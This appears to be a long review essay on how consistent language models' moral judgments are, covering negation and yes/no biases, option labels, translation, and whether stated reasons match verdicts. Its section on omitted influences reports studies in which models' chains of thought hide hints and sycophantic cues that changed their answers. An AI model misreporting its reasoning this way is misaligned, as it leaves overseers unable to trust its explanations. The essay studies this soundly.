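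To compare the versions, Elkins and Chun converted each answer into an endorsement of the act. If *d* is 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree", the endorsement *a* is

*a* = *d* for an affirmative proposal, and *a* = 1 − *d* for a negated one

Disagreeing with "He should not rob the store" therefore counts as endorsing the robbery. The Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI) is the gap between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates, where *P*(*f*) is the rate under framing *f*:

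NSI = max *P*(*f*) − min *P*(*f*)

An index of 0 means that the model endorsed the act equally often under every framing. An index of 1 means that it always endorsed the act under one framing and never under another. The average endorsement rates were:

| Proposal | Four small open models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
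| They should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| They should pursue the goal even if they must do it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| They should not pursue the goal if they must do it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

### What the index measures

The small models, with one to four billion parameters, seem to endorse acts much more often when the proposal forbids them. For the simple pair, they endorse an act 77% of the time when told that someone should not do it and 24% of the time when the proposal does not forbid it, which gives an index of 0.53 (Elkins and Chun).

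The raw answers look less perverse. An endorsement rate of 77% under "should not" means that the models disagreed with the prohibition 77% of the time. They also disagreed with the affirmative proposal 76% of the time, so the word "not" made almost no difference to their answers.

A model that always answers "disagree" would get the worst possible index, 1, because it would never endorse the act under "should" and always endorse it under "should not". A model that always answers "agree" would also score 1. In both cases, the answers would not depend on the act. A model that picked between the two answers at random would endorse the act about half the time under every framing and score close to 0. A high index can therefore come from a habit of giving the same answer, and a low index doesn't establish that a model's judgments are stable.

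Elkins and Chun provide a more informative check, which uses the rates of agreement with "should" (*p*₀) and "should not" (*p*₁). A model with a definite view of every case should have *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1 = 0. The score is −1 for a model that always disagrees and +1 for one that always agrees. The small models scored −0.54, the US models −0.08 and the Chinese models +0.16. The small models therefore tended to disagree, although Elkins and Chun call them "acquiescent", which normally means tending to agree.

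In a scenario where a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians, the small models endorsed firing 100% of the time on the converted scale, under both "should" and "should not". This means they always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that he should not, as a consistent model would. Elkins and Chun instead take the result as a sign that the models ignored the negation, but a model that ignored it would have given the same raw answer both times and scored 100% under one framing and 0% under the other.

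### What the two-option answer hides

Someone can reject a prohibition without endorsing the act. A person who thinks that a doctor may break a patient's confidence, but doesn't have to, would correctly answer "disagree" both to the proposal that she should and to the proposal that she should not. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this and treat their endorsement rates as upper limits. They argue that the distinction hardly matters in practice, because human coders who read 198 of the responses found only one that called an act permissible but not required. But the coders also found 12 responses that were undecided and 11 that refused the question or treated it as invalid, and the form offered only "agree" and "disagree" for all of these.

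The binary measure overcounted endorsements. The coders read 102 responses that it had scored as endorsements and found that 39 (38%) were not. In 25 of those 39, the model's reasoning opposed the act. All nine endorsements under the simple affirmative were genuine, but 26 of the 57 under the last and most awkward proposal were not.

Much of the apparent instability disappears when human coders judge what the models wrote. Averaged over all 16 models, the binary endorsement rate rises from about 28% under "should" to 42% under "should not" and 65% under the last proposal. The human-coded rates, weighted to represent all the responses, are 34%, 26% and 42%. The 14-point rise from the first framing to the second becomes an 8-point fall, and the 37-point rise from the first to the last shrinks to 8 points. The 34% is a rough figure because the coded sample contained few affirmative proposals.

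In 26 of the 198 responses (13%), the decision and the reasoning implied opposite views of the act. This happened in 32% of the small models' coded responses, compared with 3% to 5% for the commercial groups. One plausible cause is that the form never defined what the model was agreeing with. A model that disapproves of robbery might write "disagree" under "He should not rob the store" because it disagrees with robbing, then explain why robbery is wrong. The model would then have failed to follow the form without changing its moral view, and the reasons would be more stable than the recorded verdicts. An LLM judge couldn't replace the coders, because it never used the categories for undecided and refused answers.

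The findings for larger models are less dramatic but harder to attribute to confusion about the form. On the robbery, the US models endorsed the act 40% of the time when the prompt said "should" and 98% of the time when it said "should not", so they usually rejected both proposals. In the sample as a whole, though, their reasoning rarely contradicted their decisions. Yet they always agreed that the man should not save his daughter if he had to rob the store. It's difficult to think of a moral view that would produce all three answers.

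Negation also reduced agreement between pairs of models, from 73% under "should" to 59% under "should not". The abstract presents this as a finding about commercial models, but the main text refers only to model pairs, without limiting them to commercial models. If the pairs include the small models, part of the drop comes from those models' tendency to disagree with either wording, which counts as opposing the act under "should" and endorsing it under "should not".

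Reasoning before answering seems to help. The reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 had an index of 0.20 across all four framings, compared with 0.47 for the version without reasoning. The prompt asked for the decision before any written explanation, so the version without reasoning had to choose at once. This compares only one pair of models, though, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 0.18. Making the output as deterministic as possible didn't lower the index in the seven models that Elkins and Chun retested, so random variation is unlikely to explain the effect.

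### A preference for inaction and for "no"

Elkins and Chun tested only models, but *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, a *PNAS* study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), compared models with people. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1).

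The models recommended inaction more often than people did. They also tended to answer "no", even when "yes" to a reworded question would have meant the same thing. If a nurse has discovered fraud and the question is "Should she report it?", a model with either bias could answer "no". Asking "Should she stay silent?" separates the two biases. A model biased toward inaction will answer "yes", while one biased toward the word "no" will answer "no", which amounts to recommending that she report the fraud.

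A preference for inaction could be a moral commitment, since many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But the models preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so a commitment to following rules can't be the whole explanation. They also tended to favour the status quo when asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health. A preference for "no" is harder to defend as a moral position, because answering "no" means reporting the fraud in one wording of the question and hiding it in another.

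People in the study also preferred inaction, but less strongly than the models did, and they showed no systematic preference for "no". This difference between people and models persisted in a second study, with 474 new participants and rewritten dilemmas, and in a third based on everyday conflicts from Reddit. These comparisons are better evidence of a problem specific to models than a flip rate measured in models alone.

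Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. The version trained as a chat assistant had both biases. The version with only pretraining had neither, nor did Centaur, which researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model a good chatbot had caused the biases. The comparison supports him for this model family, but it would be stronger with evidence that the pretrained version had stable views, because a model that answers almost at random won't show a consistent preference for "no" either.

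The pattern also appears outside these dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree and found that they tend to answer "no", whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

### Separating the word from the verdict

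Reversing a question can expose a bias, but it doesn't identify the cause. A model might be responding to the word "yes" itself, to its usual place as the first option, or to the fact that it affirms whatever the question proposes. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang of Princeton separated these possible causes in ten recent models, using 20 dilemmas.

He asked whether the model approved of an act and whether it opposed it, and printed either "yes" or "no" first. The bias, *d*, is the model's rate of support for the act when "yes" expresses support, minus its rate of support when "no" does. Huang measured it separately with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first, then split it into two parts:

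position effect = ½ (*d* with "yes" first − *d* with "no" first)

word effect = ½ (*d* with "yes" first + *d* with "no" first)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias when it answered without thinking. With "yes" first, *d* was −0.91, so its support for the acts was 91 percentage points lower when it had to say "yes" to express it. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect was −0.21. Putting "no" first would therefore have reduced the bias by almost half, to −0.49, but the larger word effect would have remained. Some of this model's answers were undecodable, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the bias.

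With yes/no answers, GPT-5.6 Luna appeared to have almost no bias (−0.08). But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied what each label meant, Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether that was approval or opposition. Its score for this tendency was +0.42 on the same scale, the largest of any model. Perhaps an aversion to the word "yes" had cancelled out the tendency in the original format. An evaluator who only reversed the yes/no questions would have rated Luna among the most consistent models.

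The effects varied so much between models that no general correction for a preference for "no" would work. Claude Sonnet 5 even leaned towards "yes". Claude Haiku 4.5, which leaned strongly towards "no" when answering without thinking, also had the highest index of any commercial model in Elkins and Chun's study, at 0.71. The same answering habit may explain both results, although the two studies used different dilemmas and answer words.

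In Sonnet 4.5, thinking reduced the bias from −0.91 to about −0.21. Luna's score on the ordinary reversal test barely changed with more reasoning, but its preference for affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.22. The biases were also much smaller on dilemmas where a model had a clear view and largest where it was close to undecided, just as rewording the Reddit cases mostly changed judgments that were already close.

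### Labels on the options

Option labels can also make a model appear to have moral preferences. Takemoto gave language models choices like those in the Moral Machine experiment, about whom a self-driving car should spare, and reported that most of the models shared human preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated part of that study with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Nearly every preference reversed when they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

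The reversal came partly from how Takemoto's program generated the cases. Choosing Case 1 spared the larger group in about 75% of the comparisons by group size, and it spared old people and men about as often in the comparisons by age and gender. A model that always chose the first option would therefore have seemed to favor larger groups, old people and men, while one that always chose the second would have seemed to favor smaller groups, young people and women. With the new labels, Llama 2 almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, so its apparent preferences reversed.

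The same explanation works less well for the original labels, because Llama 2 chose Case 1 in only 53% of its valid answers. If it had ignored the people involved, this slight preference for Case 1 would have made it spare the larger group about 51.5% of the time, which is too close to half to look like a strong moral preference. Either other features of the choices also affected its answers, or the original preferences were small.

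Oh and Demberg then balanced the cases and tested four models with 16 formats. Some swapped the options, added a separator between the instructions and the cases, or ended the instructions with a question mark. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed 16% of its answers on average when the labels were still "Case 1" and "Case 2", and 25% when they were "(A)" and "(B)". It gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the cases.

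That last figure is less bad than it seems, because if the model had changed its answers at the observed rates but independently in each format, it would have stayed consistent on only about 2% of cases. The changes were evidently concentrated in certain dilemmas. The comparison also doesn't measure how often answers would change if the original prompt were repeated, and some might, since the models sampled their answers with some randomness. An 11% flip rate after adding a separator could be mostly due to chance, but the 37% flip rate after printing "Case 2" before "Case 1" is unlikely to be.

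Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in these dilemmas, but their control experiment gives a reason for caution. They asked the models to choose between killing people and sparing them, which presents no dilemma. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly more than 99% of the time on average with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters, yet it gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 64.5% of these cases. Much of its inconsistency therefore came from difficulty with unusual formats rather than with weighing lives. It was also more consistent about saving more people and saving humans over pets than about the other preferences, so it may have had a few fairly stable priorities and no settled view on fitness or gender. Since the models answered with a single label, the study can't show what reasons they would have given.

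### Removing the fixed answers

Huang also had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, rather than choose between labelled options. The rating task had 24 versions, which varied the scale, its direction and the wording. The combined ratings gave each model a position between −1 and +1 on each dilemma. These positions typically varied by about 0.14 across equivalent versions, whereas the same models showed biases of up to 0.91 on the yes/no questions.

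In another test, the models described in their own words what they would do, and two LLM judges recorded each decision. For 97.5% of the responses, both judges found that the model took a side, and they never disagreed about which side. The typical correlation between a model's written decisions and its ratings was 0.87. A high correlation means that the two methods order the dilemmas similarly, but one method could still shift every answer in the same direction relative to the other.

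These results favour one of the two hypotheses that Libert and colleagues left open. The models seem to have a fairly consistent position on each dilemma, and the yes/no format adds error to their answers. If the question's wording had created these positions, the ratings and free-text answers should not have agreed so well. But Huang never changed the stories, and many were probably in the training data, so a model might still treat the same consideration differently in a new story.

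### The same dilemma in another language

Translation changes every word of a case. If a model has a moral commitment, its verdict shouldn't change as long as the translation preserves the facts and the language has no bearing on the case. *One Model, Many Morals* tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found that their verdicts often differed between languages.

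Suppose a model tells an English speaker that she may move her father into a care home, but tells a Hindi speaker that she may not. The translation may have changed the facts, or the model may understand Hindi less well. It may also have learned that Hindi speakers tend to expect children to care for their parents at home. In that last case, the difference could be legitimate, since norms differ between communities.

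To choose between these explanations, the study compared the models' verdicts with those of people who speak each language. It used UniMoral, a set of dilemmas with human judgments collected separately in each of the six languages. It scored the models by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the correct answers a model finds with how often its answers are right. If the models were adapting to local norms, they should have matched people in each language about equally well.

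| Language | Match with speakers' own judgments (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models did not reproduce the judgments of the Hindi speakers in the study. The score is low enough to suggest a problem with answering. A model that always gave the same answer on a task with two equally common answers would score 0.33, so the Hindi result could partly reflect a preference for one option, as in the yes/no studies, rather than a different view of right and wrong.

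The ranking is less certain than the overall finding. Native judgments remove translation errors, but they don't make the six tests equally difficult. If Hindi speakers disagreed more, the majority's answer would be harder to predict. It would be fairer to compare the models with an average human annotator's score against the majority in each language. On a Chinese collection of dilemmas with Chinese judgments, the models did best in Russian, at 0.51, and almost as well in English, Chinese and Spanish. Translation into English evidently did little harm there, and the original language gave no advantage.

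The explanations varied less than the verdicts. An LLM judge classified the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, the best-performing model, by ethical framework. Utilitarian reasoning, which appeals to overall consequences, was most common in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were most common. *One Model, Many Morals* concludes that changing the language changes the judgments but does not make the moral ideas behind them local to the same degree.

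A stable moral register with unstable verdicts would produce roughly that result. But a framework is a very broad category. "He will be safer there" and "He will be lonely there" are both arguments from consequences, yet they support opposite decisions about the care home. A human expert checked the judge's labels on only 40 explanations, in English and Hindi, so the evidence for the other four languages depends entirely on the judge's labels.

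The tendency to mention duty in Hindi is also weak evidence of cultural knowledge. The paper links it to earlier research on the importance of duty and community in South Asia. But the models matched Hindi speakers' verdicts poorly, so Qwen may only have learned to associate Hindi with the vocabulary of duty. The evidence would be stronger if explanations that appealed to duty also predicted Hindi speakers' verdicts.

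The paper's evidence that models weigh values differently across languages has a similar weakness. In the translated dilemmas, words associated with care made a permissive verdict more likely in four of the six languages. On UniMoral, care had no significant effect in any language. But the first analysis scored the words in the dilemmas, while the second used questionnaire answers from the people who had judged them. There is no obvious reason for a model's verdicts to depend on answers it was never given.

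Copying is unlikely to explain the shared frameworks. When the researchers compared responses from OLMo-2, a model with public training data, with passages retrieved from that data, only about 3% of the text in its English responses matched word for word. The overlap was similarly low in the other languages. However, a model could still rely on lexical patterns without copying, for example by associating "father" and "care home" with certain arguments and expressing them in a new sentence every time.

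A better test of cultural adaptation would vary the language and the setting separately. The question about the father could be asked in English or Hindi, with the family living in Manchester or Delhi. If a model responds to local norms, its verdict and reasons should depend on the family's circumstances in both languages. If they change with the language while the city stays the same, the model is treating the language of the question as a fact about the family, and it will misjudge a Hindi speaker in Manchester.

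## Whether the stated reasons go with the verdict

A model can give the same sensible explanation every time and still have reached its verdict for some other reason. Suppose a 78-year-old man refuses an operation that would probably save his life, and his doctor asks a model whether to respect the refusal. The model answers that he should, because the man understands that he may die and the decision is his. It gives much the same answer however the doctor words the question. The man's understanding may have led to this verdict. But the model might have advised operating on a 30-year-old who understood the risk just as well, and it may mention understanding only because people usually defend a patient's refusal that way.

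A reason is consistent with a verdict if it supports the verdict, as the man's understanding supports respecting his refusal. It is faithful if it names something that helped produce the verdict, and predictive if it helps a reader forecast the model's next verdict, for example on a delirious patient.

Anyone can check consistency by reading the answer. The "moral decoupling" that Kasat and colleagues reported would be a failure of consistency, and so were the explanations that contradicted decisions in the negation experiments. Faithfulness is harder to check, because a convincing explanation can be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg, who in 2020 separated how plausible an explanation seems to people from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and treated faithfulness as a matter of degree.

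An unfaithful explanation can still help predict a model's verdicts. Suppose the model's explanation cites the patient's understanding of the risk, but its verdict actually depends on whether the patient has signed a refusal form. Patients who understand their situation usually sign one, so a doctor who believed the explanation would predict most verdicts correctly. The predictions would fail only for unusual patients, such as one who understands the risk but hasn't signed anything.

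### Changing the facts of the case

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) turns faithfulness into something researchers can measure. A consideration's causal effect is how much the model's answer changes when that consideration changes. Its implied effect is how often the model's explanations say that it mattered. The explanations are faithful to the extent that the two match. For the man who refuses the operation, a test could go like this:

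1. Put the original case to the model many times, and record its verdicts and the considerations it cites.
2. Change a consideration that it cites. The man now has a high fever and cannot say what the operation is for.
3. Restore that fact and change one that the model never cites. The man is now 30.
4. Compare both changes with how much the verdicts vary when the original case is repeated.

The table gives invented results for two models whose explanations cite only the man's understanding.

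| Version of the case (invented results) | Model A respects the refusal | Model B respects the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 95% |
| Original, repeated | 93% | 94% |
| He doesn't understand the operation | 15% | 91% |
| He is 30 instead of 78 | 92% | 38% |

Model A's explanation is faithful as far as these versions can show. Model B gives the same explanation, but the man's understanding made almost no difference to its verdict and his age made a large one.

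Real results are harder to interpret. If the man had also signed a directive years earlier, Model A might still respect his refusal after he became confused, because the directive alone was enough. His understanding would then look irrelevant even if it had contributed to the original verdict. The edit can also change more than one fact, since a man with a high fever is probably sicker and may need the operation sooner.

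A model's answers and explanations also vary by chance between identical runs, so running each version once isn't enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that faithfulness tests overlook this variation.

Researchers also have to choose which changes to test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they need to justify this choice, and can do so by considering what the explanation is for and what the rules require it to disclose. Its example is a lender's notice explaining an unfavourable decision. In the hospital example, a doctor worried about confused patients would need the third row of the table, while a regulator looking for age discrimination would need the fourth.

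Another method lets the model choose the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model write a version of the input that would change its answer, then checks whether the answer changes. It also measures how small the edit is, because a model could change almost any verdict by rewriting the whole case.

All these methods compare a model's outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's remark that existing tests can be seen as measuring whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. This seriously limits what the methods can show about how a model reaches its verdicts. The limit matters less for moral commitments, because a commitment is a pattern in how verdicts depend on considerations, and changing the facts tests that dependence directly.

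### Changing the reasoning

A model writes a post-hoc explanation after its verdict, so the explanation can't have produced the verdict and can only describe what did. The model writes a chain of thought before the answer and processes it while writing the answer, so researchers can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they found that how much the chain of thought influenced the answer varied substantially between tasks. *RFEval* (2026) also inserts flawed reasoning. It counts a model as faithful if the model openly corrects the flaw, but as unfaithful if the model corrects it silently, since the written reasoning then no longer leads to the answer.

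*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a more lenient standard. The model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, then answers the same question in a new session where it is shown the rewritten explanation. If it now gives the answer the rewrite supports, the original explanation counts as faithful. A model that always followed the explanation it was shown would pass every time, even if its own explanations never named what had produced its answers.

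*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models that sometimes act against their own moral judgment when a scenario gives them an incentive to. The researchers asked two such models to think about what was at stake before acting, and compared this with a non-moral thinking task of the same length. Llama-3.1 made the wrong choice about 30% as often after the moral task as after the other one, and OLMo-3 about 72% as often. The proportions were nearly the same when the researchers removed the incentive.

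Moral deliberation therefore changed what these models did, and the extra text alone can't explain the change. But the result doesn't show that any particular consideration in the reasoning was responsible. On OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm accounted for about a third of the effect (uncertainty range 18% to 64%). Some of the benefit may come simply from having moral language in the model's context when it chooses.

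### Duties before the verdict, consequences after

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared the reasons models give before and after a verdict. Consequentialism judges an act by its results, while deontology judges it by whether it respects moral duties and rules, whatever the results.

The researchers wrote 640 versions of a trolley problem in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. Each group had one to five people. The groups could differ in age, gender, social status and fitness, and in half the dilemmas they also differed in size. The models wrote their reasoning either before or after the choice, and most answered each dilemma five times.

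The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the reasoning into 16 rationales, which they had identified by reading about 100 responses. They classed eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or saving whoever will contribute most to society, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone as equal, protecting the vulnerable or choosing at random.

To summarise the results, Samway and colleagues used a score that is in effect

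gap = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D* + *O*)

where *C*, *D* and *O* are the weights of the consequentialist, deontological and other rationales. The most relevant rationale in a response has a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on. A response that appeals mainly to future contributions and secondarily to equality would score (1 − 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.33. A gap of 1 means that every reason is about consequences, and −1 that every reason is about duties.

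| Average over all models | Reasons before the verdict | Reasons after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, all dilemmas | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Gap, age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Gap, gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Gap, social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Gap, fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| Larger group saved | 79.2% | 64.1% |

Samway and colleagues conclude that chains of thought favour duties, while post-hoc explanations shift towards consequences. The shift is clear in every category, but these averages don't support the claim that chains of thought favour duties overall. Excluding the few reasons coded as "other", a gap of 0.052 means about 53% of the weighted reasons in chains of thought were about consequences, compared with about 62% in post-hoc explanations. Chains of thought favoured duties only in the dilemmas about gender and social status.

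Samway and colleagues suggest that the shift may be due to rationalisation. A model that has to choose first may rely more on learned associations, such as between occupation and a person's worth, and then construct a consequentialist justification. They also found that the reasons models gave before the verdict correlated more strongly with how often they saved the larger group than reasons given afterwards. They take this as a sign that chains of thought are more faithful than post-hoc explanations. But the correlation is across models, not individual choices. Models that often mention the number of lives also tend to save more people, which could be true even if mentioning the number never affected any choice.

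The results for reasoning models make it doubtful that timing alone causes the shift. Samway and colleagues paired six of these models with similar ordinary models that also reasoned before choosing. Five of the six reasoning models appealed more to consequences than their counterparts did. On average, their gap was about 0.16 higher, almost as large as the 0.18 difference between reasons given before and after a verdict. If deliberating before a choice naturally led models to appeal to duties, the reasoning models should have done so at least as much as the ordinary ones.

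The shift could also arise because the two prompts call for different kinds of writing. The prompt for reasoning before the verdict asked for a "Scratchpad" covering the relevant factors. Models given that label tended to write the scratchpad first even when told to decide first, so the researchers changed the label to "Reasoning" for the post-hoc condition. A model asked for a scratchpad is likely to survey the issues, including the equal value of every life. A model that has already chosen a doctor over a criminal has to say something in the doctor's favour, and future contributions to society are an obvious reason to give. If so, the shift alone doesn't show that the post-hoc explanations are dishonest.

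The two sets of reasons also often support different choices, because models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first. A fairer comparison would include only dilemmas in which a model chose the same group in both conditions.

The coding of the rationales adds further doubt. It counts treating everyone as equal as a duty, yet models that cited equality more often also saved the larger group more often. Most consequentialists would accept the argument "Every life counts equally, so save the five." Samway and colleagues acknowledge that many of the rationales could fit either consequentialism or deontology.

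The judge also made mistakes. In one published example, a model compares five men with five homeless people and finds no clear reason to favour either group. It then says that choosing the group of higher social standing may be slightly preferable, but saves the homeless people. This reason contradicts the choice, yet the judge coded it as helping the underprivileged. Human annotators checked only 64 responses, all with the reasoning first, so the judge's accuracy on post-hoc explanations is unknown. Genre and coding could plausibly account for the whole of a shift this size. Rationalisation is also possible, but the study didn't test for it.

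Another of its results bears more directly on whether explanations reflect commitments. When the researchers gave nine models the original scenario and three paraphrases of it, differences between models accounted for 92.9% of the variation in the gap, and the paraphrasing for only 1.7%. Each model seems to have a characteristic mix of reasons that changes little when the scenario is reworded.

But training can change that mix without much effect on the overall pattern of choices. Samway and colleagues compared one model, Tülu 2 13B, with versions trained further on different collections of preferred and rejected replies. Training on Stack Exchange replies raised the gap by 0.10 and left the rate of saving the larger group at 57%. Training on Chatbot Arena replies raised the gap by 0.24 but the rate by only four percentage points. Individual choices may have changed more than the overall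 rates did. Even so, if the reasons had been producing the choices, we would expect such a large change in the reasons to have a clearer effect.

### Influences that explanations omit

The best-known tests of faithfulness add a cue that shouldn't affect the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions its influence. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young, they added cues to reasoning problems, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

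In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models by adding hints of six kinds to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

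Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same kinds of hint. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that contained one. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This wide range suggests that training can greatly reduce how often models fail to acknowledge a hint.

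The average rate was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which tempt a model to go along with someone else's answer. These hints matter most for moral advice, because people who describe a quarrel often reveal which verdict they want. They are also the hardest to score. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and agreement between methods on sycophancy hints was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance.

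Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. He infers that models recognise the influence of hints and systematically suppress it. But a final answer to a multiple-choice question is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning, so models could omit the hint without specifically tending to conceal it.

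Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also give unfaithful explanations on standard test questions without them. Reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones, but not entirely faithful.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a correct answer, which makes it easy to define an improper influence. In a moral case, the cue may be relevant to the verdict, like the man's claim in the caffeine case that he had done nothing wrong. If that claim turned the verdict against him, a faithful explanation would still have to mention it as well as his girlfriend's autonomy.

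### Forecasting the next verdict

An explanation that omits some influences may still be quite useful for predicting what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They also argue that hint tests will become less useful as hints stop changing newer models' answers.

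Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then tried to predict its answer to a similar question, once with the explanation and once without. The questions came from seven collections, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and the Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

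normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, or about 35%. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 36.5%.

On the moral dilemmas, the average gain was 6%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes, the highest of the seven. If a reader could already forecast 70% of a model's moral choices, a 6% gain would raise that to 71.8%. For the four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models, the explanations made the forecasts worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the predictors made about 30% more errors with the explanations than without them.

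GPT-5.2 gave an especially misleading explanation in a case where going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". That reason was consistent with the choice, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, sparing the women both times. Each model answered each version only once, so this could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same case, which makes chance less likely.

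The broader evidence that models avoid admitting to preferences about gender or social status is weak. In the income questions, changing a person's sex or race did not make misleading explanations more common. In the moral dilemmas, comparisons of social status raised the risk of a misleading explanation by only about a tenth. Mayne and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from differences between the collections, which vary in difficulty and in many other ways, but they note that *Walk the Talk?* also found models less faithful on ethical issues.

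Random variation probably isn't the main cause of the failed forecasts. Mayne and colleagues repeated the questions with two models and calculated the highest gain possible from knowing each model's usual answer to every question. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the models' explanations gave gains of about 35% for both. These figures combine all subjects, so chance could still play a larger role in the moral dilemmas.

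The explanations may have helped partly by correcting the predictors' tendency to expect changes of answer that didn't happen. In cases where the model kept its answer, they predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Almost any confident explanation might persuade a reader that a model will stick to its answer.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanation had any special value by replacing it with one from a model outside its family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations led to better forecasts in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, and in the moral dilemmas the models' own explanations were only 0.9 points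 better. Most of what a reader learned could therefore have come from another model's account of why someone might give that answer. This could still be real information about the model if different models decide in similar ways.

Training can make a model's explanations more useful for predicting its answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that cited location as a key feature of a problem, although its answers to related questions suggested that location hardly mattered. After training, it gave a reason that better matched its answers. In another example, the trained model reasoned towards its own answer, then said that it was deferring to the user's opinion. A model trained this way might tell the doctor that it supports respecting the refusal mainly because the doctor does. That explanation would be faithful, but it would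 also be evidence that the model had no stable commitment on the question.

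## Consistency across different cases and under objections

If a model is committed to honesty, honesty should also affect its verdicts in other cases and keep its weight when someone objects. Researchers check whether a model's choices between values fit a ranking, whether the principles it endorses predict its verdicts on particular cases, and whether it abandons a verdict without being given a good reason.

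### Rankings of values

Someone who thinks that lying is worse than disloyalty, and that disloyalty is worse than unfairness, should also think that lying is worse than unfairness. This property is called transitivity, and no ranking from worst to least bad can describe choices that lack it.

Models choose with some randomness, so researchers estimate how often a model puts one value ahead of another. Suppose a model puts honesty ahead of loyalty 80% of the time, loyalty ahead of fairness 70%, and fairness ahead of honesty 60%. Its usual preferences go in a circle, so they can't come from a single ranking with occasional mistakes.

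Switching between several rankings wouldn't produce these numbers either. A ranking can put fairness above honesty only if it also puts loyalty above honesty or fairness above loyalty. The model does the former 20% of the time and the latter 30%, so it could put fairness above honesty at most 50% of the time, not 60%. In general, if *P*(*x*,*y*) is the probability of putting *x* ahead of *y*, any mix of rankings must satisfy

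*P*(*x*,*y*) + *P*(*y*,*z*) − *P*(*x*,*z*) ≤ 1

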